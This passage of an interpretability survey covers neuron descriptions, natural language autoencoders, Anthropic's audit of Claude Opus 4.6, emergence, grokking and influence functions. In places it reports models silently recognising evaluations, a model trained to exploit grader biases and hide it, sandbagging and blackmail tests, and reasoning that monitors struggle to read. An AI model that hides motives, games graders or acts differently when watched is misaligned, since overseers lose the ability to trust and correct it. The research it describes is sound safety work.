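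This evidence comes from a single model with 2 billion parameters. The problem is likely to come up in larger models because training transcoders for them takes much more compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training cross-layer transcoders takes about 210 GPU-hours for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 for the 9-billion-parameter version, which they pair with a larger dictionary and more training text. Researchers who study a modified model will be tempted to reuse transcoders trained on the original, and they could not tell from a high completeness score whether those transcoders still cover what changed.

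## Descriptions of neurons and activations written by language models

An attribution graph is only readable if its nodes have labels. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, and a person labelling one per minute would need 57 years without a break, so language models write most of the labels. In 2023, researchers also used language models to describe networks' own neurons, but the results were so poor that most of the field preferred learned dictionaries such as sparse autoencoders. In 2026, several groups went back to neurons and found them much easier to describe, while others trained models to translate an entire activation into a few paragraphs.

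### How a model labels a neuron

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on a large amount of text and record how strongly the neuron responds to each token.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, the passages with the strongest activations and ask what they have in common.
3. Give another model, the scorer, this description and some new passages, and ask it to predict where the neuron is active.
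4. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

If the passages that activate a neuron most strongly contain "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the explainer model may write the description "mathematical terms". The scorer model will then predict activity on "theorem", and the score falls if the neuron does not activate on that word.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls how hard neurons were to interpret in 2023. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. At Anthropic, the median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same neuron.

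In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the scoring as a self-referential loop, because language models both write and grade the explanations, and nobody has a correct description to compare them with. Different explainers often contradict each other about the same latent. A low score can mean that the explainer missed a shared topic or word ending, or that the latent has no coherent pattern. Kim and colleagues use several explainers and scores, and treat agreement among them as a sign of reliability. This helps people decide which of 16,384 latents to inspect, but models trained on similar text may agree because they make the same mistakes.

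### The neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published by the company Goodfire in November, makes the most detailed case for neurons. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. Each layer of the model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

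Its neurons differ from the simple kind because each one multiplies two weighted sums of the vector x that the MLP reads:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The neuron's activation is the product of SiLU(g · x), which works as a gate, and u · x, which can have either sign. If g · x is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u · x is 2 and about −5.7 when u · x is −2. The neuron adds its fixed output vector to the residual stream in the first case and subtracts it in the second. Cammarata calls the positive and negative halves of a neuron's range its poles and judges each separately, since they can have different functions.

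Tigges and colleagues first tested how many activations matter. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above the 97th percentile for that neuron or below the 3rd.

They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped each neuron's activations into modes, which are distinct functions in the computation. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the effect. Some were polysemantic, with several unrelated functions.

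Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways. A model that had only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Another test removed the neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description:

share recovered = (loss without the neuron − loss with simulated values) / (loss without the neuron − lowest loss that restoration can reach)

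Values simulated from the descriptions recovered 73% of the reduction in loss achieved by the best possible restoration. For example, if removing a neuron raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10 and the best possible restoration lowers it to 2.02, the simulated values would lower it to about 2.04. In the third test, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is perhaps the most convincing result, because a description that merely fitted the examples would not help much to produce more extreme ones.

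The 95% accuracy is easier to overrate. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 100, and its description is wrong about 5% of both active and inactive passages. In 10,000 passages, the description will correctly flag 95 of the 100 active ones but also flag 495 inactive ones, so only 16% of the flagged passages activate the neuron. Using random text for comparison also makes the test easier to pass. The description "Colorado" would pass for both a neuron for Colorado and a neuron for American states in general if none of the random passages mentioned Utah.

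### Wider claims for neurons

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata reports that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, but presents the essay as a working hypothesis and its percentages as rough indications.

On this account, many of a neuron's seemingly unrelated functions came from one function expanding into neighbouring ones. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Other cases resulted from faults in the tools. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have several unrelated functions, but many of them turned out to be predicting that "boat" came next. The tool missed this because it analysed only the preceding text.

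The rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure how much neurons have changed, because the models, the tools and the definition of "interpretable" all differ. The newer figure also counts each pole separately and depends on how many weak activations one includes.

Two other studies give different reasons for analysing neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder latents. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

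A description based on when a neuron is active can miss what the neuron does. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", but an automated description of this kind did not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read these outputs. According to the October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), this tool averages gradients over many token positions to get one linear map per layer. The reading is therefore an average slope and has the same limitations as other slope-based estimates. A neuron could look simple even if later layers use its output in unusual ways on a few prompts.

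### What a 2.9% rise in loss can hide

A 2.9% rise in loss is small but not negligible. In early scaling studies, loss fell roughly in proportion to training compute raised to the power −0.05, so a model with 2.9% higher loss has had a little over half the training compute. The GPT-4 reconstruction was worse, equivalent to keeping 10% of the compute, even though it replaced only one layer.

The disappearance of a skill that matters on one token in 200 might also add only 0.02 to the average loss. If the original loss is 2, a 2.9% rise is 0.058, so almost three such skills could have disappeared. The disappearance of a behaviour that matters on one token in 100,000 would not be visible at all. The result shows that the weak activations contribute little to ordinary prediction, but they could still be essential to rare behaviours.

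The size of the removed share also depends on what one counts. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that Goodfire left one expert untouched, the one that processes every token. Counting its neurons, the model kept about 18% of those active on each token, not 7.8%. (Ranking all of them together would have brought this down to 12% for the same loss.)

The critics then tested 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each has to keep per token to stay within a 2.9% rise. In every ordinary family, larger models needed a smaller share, which in Gemma 3 fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster, so the number needed went up:

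| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Whether large models are "clean" depends on whether one cares about the share or the count of neurons. The count matters more to someone who wants to read a computation, since 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs for a single token.

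inneratom-ai also found that expert neurons in two other mixture-of-experts models looked unusually selective mainly because the router had already sorted the tokens. When the researchers sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it sees.

Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), objects in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* to the kind of text used. Interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behaviour, so the descriptions should also work on nonsense, tokens known to cause strange outputs, attempts to get around safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. The post's proposed standard is that an explanation should predict behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

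This matters most for rare modes, which an attacker would look for. Goodfire's appendix describes a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes. If a mode accounts for one in 1,000 of a neuron's strong activations, a description that omits it will score almost as well on both the 95% test and the 73% test.

### From readable neurons to the behaviour they produce

Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions one neuron at a time. If later layers compensate for a missing neuron, removing it does little damage. A simulation of that neuron then has little to recover, so the test cannot distinguish a good description from a bad one. The test also doesn't show whether the errors would cancel or build up if thousands of neurons were simulated at once.

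EleutherAI, a research group, has described a more demanding test for sparse autoencoder latents. A language model would simulate all the latents' activations from their written descriptions, and researchers would patch the simulated activations into the network. If the descriptions were complete, the network would behave almost as before. Carried out in full, this would amount to rewriting the model in ordinary language. Goodfire's results are far from that, and the experiment would be extremely expensive to run on a large model.

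An accurate description of when a component is active can still be a poor guide to its effects. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two transcoder latents that were both active on the word "green" and had similar strongest examples. When researchers suppressed the first, the model answered "Red" when asked for the colour of grass, but suppressing the second did not change the answer. The second latent affected colour codes instead. When the question was about the hexadecimal code for green, suppressing it changed the answer to the code for blue.

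The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents in each group and scored the position of the right one from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so guessing would average 0.5. The score was 0.457 when the model saw only the strongest examples, which are the standard evidence for a label. It improved to 0.355 when the model also saw the tokens each latent promotes and the later latents it connects to. The sample is tiny and the test used latents rather than neurons, but the standard evidence was barely better than guessing for identifying which latent affected the answer. Goodfire's method should also do better than the strongest examples alone because it includes downstream neurons.

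Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, argue that even a perfect set of readable units would have misleading weights between them. All the units read from and write to the same residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are units. This may be why many of the largest weights between Haiku's latents connect pairs that are never active together. They studied a one-layer transformer, so it is unclear how many of the weights between units in a large model are interference.

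Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact. A list of them therefore gives a reader a fair idea of what the model is using. It does not yet give the rule by which the neurons combine, which is the subject of the complex-systems objection.

Neurons may be useful without such a rule. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, with no further training. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained ones.

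### Training a model to put an activation into words

Describing neurons still leaves a reader with thousands of short labels for each token. A natural language autoencoder instead produces one text for the whole activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads z and tries to recover the activation:

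z = verbaliser(h)

ĥ = reconstructor(z)

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and writes down what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
2. The verbaliser writes several texts for each activation, and reinforcement learning rewards those from which the reconstructor gets closest to h. The reconstructor trains on the same texts at the same time. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from readable language.

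The first stage is necessary because an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense. In early experiments that skipped this stage, some runs ended in garbled text even though the reconstruction kept improving.

The standard measure of reconstruction quality is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. It was 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage of training and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. The texts also became more informative on five tests where the researchers knew in advance what the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on one classification test for Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show progress during training but don't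 show that the activation is needed to do well.

Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder's descriptions are true. In a later experiment on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, researchers had Claude write deliberately false summaries for the first stage of training. The resulting autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one, but a model that judged its claims about the text rated them only 0.7% accurate on average. The normal version's accuracy fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Both versions usually got the last token of the passage right, which may be enough for much of the reconstruction.

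The version for Claude Opus 4.6 is much more accurate. About 64% of its claims about a text's theme were correct, but only 28% of its claims about named people or things and 24% of its claims about details were. For example, on a passage about Korean royal records, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and it succeeded mainly by suggesting hypotheses that researchers could check in other ways. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the verbaliser's texts repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming answer well before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in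 the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The texts suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Latents for a number ending in 91 were active on the original problem, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

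The most important use of these descriptions in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) was to look for signs that the model recognised a test without saying so. The researchers translated the activations of 50 random tokens from each response into text, and flagged the response if any of the 50 texts indicated awareness of being evaluated. The share of flagged responses exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of these the visible output never mentioned a test. The share was 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% in real conversations.

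These numbers depend on the rule that one text in 50 is enough to flag a response. If the verbaliser wrongly mentioned a test in one text out of 1,000, and these errors were independent, the rule would flag about 5% of responses that involved no awareness of being tested. Differences between evaluations are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say. The rule can also miss many cases of awareness. In an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, more responses openly mentioned a test than were flagged, and even the texts for tokens right next to such a remark could contain no hint of it.

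A further experiment used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit the known biases of a grading model and to hide this. Without access to the training data, an AI auditor using a natural language autoencoder discovered this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. With other interpretability tools, the auditor succeeded in less than 3% of attempts. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not what connected them.

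The verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had been trained on the same invented research paper about biased grading. Its texts sometimes named that paper, and they may have come partly from what it learned in training rather than from the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor, since either source reveals the motive, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the model was computing on a particular prompt.

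### Telling a reading from a guess

The verbaliser can still guess even though it never sees the prompt. An activation usually reveals the topic of the text, and the first stage of training teaches the verbaliser to write what another model would infer from such a text. It can therefore identify the topic and add details that usually go with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used several checks for such guessing, none of which is enough alone.

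Claims about the prompt are easy to check against it. Correct claims also tended to recur in the descriptions for neighbouring tokens, so the researchers trust repeated themes more than single details. But a guess based on the topic would recur too, because neighbouring tokens usually share a topic. A more direct test is to delete a claim and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge a single claim.

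Another danger is that the two copies could develop a private code that hides information in the choice or order of words. The researchers tested for this by shuffling the texts, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the texts.

Claims about what the model believes are harder to check, because nobody can look up the answer. The researchers instead changed something that should affect the belief and checked whether the texts changed too. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real use lowered the measured awareness of being tested, or left it unchanged, on all eleven evaluations. Adding a steering vector for this awareness raised the measure, and subtracting the vector lowered it. The steering result is less informative than it looks, because the verbaliser may just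 be describing the vector the researchers added.

Editing the verbaliser's text and converting it back into an activation tests whether the text's content affects behaviour. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but used a system prompt to reveal that even numbers earned a reward. The model usually gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation, which made odd answers more common. The edited text did not mention odd numbers as the desired answer, so the edit probably worked by changing what the model represented about the reward. However, the model's tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce it with the public version of the model.

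The most useful comparison would ask another model for the same explanation, giving it the prompt but not the activation. Only what the original explanation adds to this second one can be credited to the activation. The language-switching and calculation cases come close to meeting this standard, since their prompts gave little reason to expect a Russian answer or a disregarded tool result. A good reader could often make a claim such as "this looks like a test" from the prompt alone.

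### Asking questions instead

Activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in December 2025, let researchers ask a specific question about an activation, such as whether it represents the current situation as a test. This makes them convenient for checking a definite hypothesis. Researchers train them on questions with known answers, such as what topic an earlier instruction gave the model, but cannot make such examples for information they have no independent way to establish.

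The question also gives the oracle something to guess from, so an unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence than a "yes" to the question of whether the model thinks the user is Russian. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10% in either direction. In a test about sandbagging (deliberately giving poor answers), one oracle answered a query about bypassing electronic locks with a confident but invented story about memorable brand names. The researchers think their narrow training data made both problems worse.

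The two methods can work together, but the benefit is uncertain. Oracles started from a trained verbaliser did better than those started from the unmodified model, but first training an oracle to reproduce the words before an activation often worked about as well and needed less compute.

### Non-linear content without a mechanism

A verbaliser can in principle detect concepts that no linear probe can, because it is a full transformer with its own softmaxes and activation functions. This gives text an important advantage over a list of directions. For an Othello model, a verbaliser could combine whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent with whose turn it is, and write "black". It could also name a day of the week that an activation encodes as a position on a circle, and the reconstructor could turn the name back into that position.

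This flexibility is also the problem, because the verbaliser would have computed the colour itself, like the non-linear probes for Othello. A linear probe is less capable, but it is also much less able to produce an answer that the activations don't represent.

The text also doesn't explain how the activation came about. The verbaliser reads one position at one layer, so it cannot show which earlier tokens or components produced the content, or what later layers do with it. It might report that the answer to 36 + 59 will be 95 without revealing that the model works out the sum's rough size and its last digit separately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their tool gives no insight into the algorithms a model implements. The reading also depends on the layer. In the experiment with the hidden motive, a verbaliser trained on a later layer still mentioned particular habits but not the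 motive behind them.

*Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a partial remedy, a verbaliser that reads the change between the input and the output of several layers. At best, it would describe the layers' combined effect, and it would still give the same description to two different procedures with the same result.

Some information may not be expressible in words. A model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to name the trigger, even though other techniques can detect it in the activations. The method also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so translating a 10,000-token conversation at one layer takes 5 million tokens.

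### Anthropic's change of priorities

In the year to December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. It now favours research likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier.

One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is the need to investigate what models were representing when they acted in recent incidents, including attacks on real computer systems.

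Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. In the team's blackmail evaluation, the tool found no sign of awareness at tokens right beside an explicit statement of it, so finding no problem with the tool does not show that a model has none.

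## Abilities that appear suddenly during training or with scale

Most interpretability tools examine a model after its training has ended. They may reveal how the model adds two numbers, but not when it learned to or which training texts it learned from. This matters for safety because tests on a smaller model or an earlier stage of training are a poor guide to the final model if dangerous abilities can appear abruptly.

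### Sudden gains and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One example is a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers thought the model's design might be the reason. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing without any major change in design.

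Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that such jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability of a correct answer = p¹⁰

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
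|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 adds only 11 percentage points to the strict score, but raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 adds 80. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. At 0.50, the model gets about one answer in 1,000 right, so it will usually score zero on a 100-question test.

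Multiple-choice tests have a similar threshold. If the probability a model gives to the correct answer on a two-option question rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric can make gradual improvement look sudden, using GPT-3 models of different sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens of each answer needed correcting, the models improved smoothly with size. When they required the whole answer to be correct, even the small models scored above chance, given enough test questions. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple choice. The LaMDA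 models' sudden gains disappeared when the researchers switched from multiple-choice scores to Brier scores.

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether strict scoring could explain the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models assigned steadily higher probabilities to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they considered this explanation incomplete, because it doesn't account for the sudden improvement in the intermediate steps of long solutions, and because the jumps also occur in classification tasks. Classification accuracy has the same kind of threshold as multiple choice, though, which weakens the second point.

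Du and colleagues offer a stronger reply, discussed in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). They compared models by their loss on the training objective instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, and this threshold remained when they used continuous metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) finds that several continuous measures of a small model's output change abruptly at the same time during training.

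In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in behaviour but not all. Which jumps reflect a real change in the model's mechanism remains an open question. Part of the disagreement is about the definition of "emergent". Another survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer metric shows it growing smoothly.

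Sudden gains can still be harmful even if the metric argument is correct. Someone who needs a working ten-token answer has little use for one with two mistakes, so for that person the jump from 0.11 to 0.90 is real. Under the metric argument, researchers may be able to predict the jump if they measure the accuracy per token beforehand.

A smooth average doesn't rule out abrupt learning either. If a model learns 1,000 skills at different times, and each one suddenly lowers the loss by 0.001, the total loss falls by 1 in what looks like a smooth curve. Conversely, Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which many attention heads slowly learned to continue repeated sequences, and their combined effect produced a sharp jump.

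### What one finished model cannot show

Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier in a text, for example, they help the model predict "Sally" after the next "Aunt". Switching them off in a finished model shows that the model depends on them, but not when they formed or whether their formation gave the model this ability.

Olsson and colleagues (2022), whose work Barez and colleagues summarise, tracked how a model's ability to learn from earlier text changed during training. They subtracted the model's loss on the 50th token of a passage from its loss on the 500th. This score improved sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, just as induction heads formed, while the overall loss showed only a small bump.

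"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports an experiment that built part of the induction mechanism into the architecture, so that a single layer could do the rest. One-layer models gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier. This is much better evidence of a cause than switching heads off at the end of training.

A mechanism found at the end of training may differ from the one that first produced the ability. Components can change roles while the algorithm stays the same, and some induction heads later take on a different function. An explanation tested on one checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) may therefore fail on another.

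### A small network that learned modular addition

The most complete explanation of a sudden jump comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap round to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but failed on the others until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

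The network turns each number into an angle on several circles and adds the angles with trigonometric identities, much like the larger models that represent numbers on a helix. Its logit for each possible answer c is approximately

logit(c) = Σ_k α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and α_k is a weight. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

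One circle would not be enough to single out the right answer. For k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high still gets a cosine of 0.998, while the right answer gets 1. With all five circles weighted equally, the same wrong answer totals only 1.4, compared with 5 for the right one.

The formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while removing everything except these frequencies reduced it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues then used the mechanism to define two progress measures, which they calculated throughout training:

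- Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies, so it falls as the mechanism becomes able to solve the task.
- Excluded loss removes the five frequencies and measures performance on the training pairs. It rises as the network comes to depend on the mechanism instead of memorised answers.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
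| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the mechanism grew steadily while the losses on both training pairs and new pairs stayed flat, so an observer who saw only the network's performance would not have noticed the change. The jump in performance came afterwards, when weight decay, which pushes the parameters to stay small during training, removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the mechanism.

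However, Nanda and colleagues could calculate the progress measures only because they already knew the mechanism. They found the five frequencies in the finished network, so nobody could have tracked those frequencies during the first run. They also point out that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that the measures apply only to this task and don't predict when the jump will come.

Another network might need different measures even for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce different circuits. There is more agreement about the role of weight decay. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which analyses two-layer networks throughout training, also describes grokking as a three-stage process in which weight decay removes unneeded frequencies.

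It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. Barez and colleagues note that language models are trained with a different amount of data, strength of weight decay and number of passes through the data than the small network, and that nobody has shown that the quantitative results carry over. In the small network, grokking did not happen without weight decay or something similar. With enough training data, the delay between learning the training pairs and learning the new ones disappeared, though the loss on both still fell sharply.

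### Influence functions

Influence functions take a different approach. They estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training text counted slightly more, and they don't require researchers to know the mechanism. With θ for the parameters, z for the training text and M for a measure of behaviour, such as the loss on a particular answer:

influence of z on M = −∇M(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The two gradients describe how M and the loss L on the training text change with each parameter. H is the Hessian of the average training loss. Its inverse describes how far the parameters move when the text is given more weight, since moving them also raises the loss on other training texts. They move furthest in directions where the average loss curves least. If M is a loss, a negative influence means that giving the text more weight would lower M.

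Suppose a model has two parameters, the training loss has curvature 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second, and both gradients are (1, 1). The influence is then −(1/10 + 1/0.1) = −10.1, nearly all of it from the second, flatter direction. If the loss were completely flat in that direction, the influence would be undefined. Researchers therefore add a constant, called damping, to every curvature. This keeps the result finite but can change it a lot. In this example, damping of 0.1 would roughly halve the influence, to −5.1.

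The inverse is the expensive part. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the Hessian has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Hessian-vector products avoid writing it out, but finding the inverse's effect on one gradient takes many of them. An approximation called EK-FAC makes the problem manageable:

1. Replace the Hessian with a related matrix, the Gauss–Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature, and add damping.
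2. Ignore interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own smaller matrix.
3. Treat a layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs as independent, which splits its matrix into two much smaller ones that can be inverted separately.
4. Correct the strength of the curvature in each direction of the result.

For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, the third step reduces 10¹⁶ entries to 200 million. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) relied on this reduction to analyse models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters.

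Because the patterns of influence varied considerably with model size, Grosse and colleagues were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the larger AI assistant whose answers they studied. They also traced only pretraining data, so their results concern how the model learned to produce a response, not why the finished assistant gave that response over others.

### What influence functions estimate

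The formula comes from statistics and assumes that training has reached a single minimum that curves upwards in every direction. Large neural networks have many equally good solutions, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the original formula is undefined under these conditions.

For simple models such as logistic regression, influence functions do predict what happens when researchers remove a training example and retrain. For neural networks, they often don't. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the discrepancy into five parts:

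| Source | What causes the difference |
|---|---|
| Warm start | The formula starts from the trained parameters, while retraining starts from scratch |
| Proximity | Damping keeps the parameters close to where they were |
| Non-convergence | Training stopped early, so some of the change from retraining comes only from training for longer |
| Linearisation | The formula uses a slope in place of the true response |
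| Solver | The inverse is only approximate |

The first three caused most of the discrepancy. For most networks, the other two were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues therefore argue that influence functions give a fairly accurate answer to a different question, which they define by a new objective:

minimise: average change in predictions + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_trained‖²

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data, the second gives the text z a little more weight, and the third keeps the parameters near their trained values. Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function. It describes how the finished model would respond to this small change in weighting, and is well defined even if training stopped early.

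This is enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, but not for finding where an ability came from. A text that helped to start an ability early in training may have almost no influence at the end, when thousands of other texts support it. Grosse and colleagues validated their estimates against the response function, not against retraining from scratch. Good agreement therefore supports the approximations in EK-FAC, but doesn't show what the model would have learned without a given text.

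### Following influence through training

An alternative is TracIn, which Barez and colleagues describe. It estimates a training text's total effect by multiplying the text's gradient by the gradient for a test text at several checkpoints, then summing the results, weighted by the learning rate. TracIn needs no inverse Hessian, but the sum can hide changes during training. If a text helps by 3 units early on and harms by 3 units later, its total is zero.

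Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, measure the influence at each stage separately. Their method, the Bayesian influence function, works as follows:

1. Take a checkpoint and draw many slightly different sets of parameters around it.
2. Measure the losses on the training text and the test text for each set.
3. Calculate how the two losses vary together.

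influence of z on M = −Cov(L(z), M)

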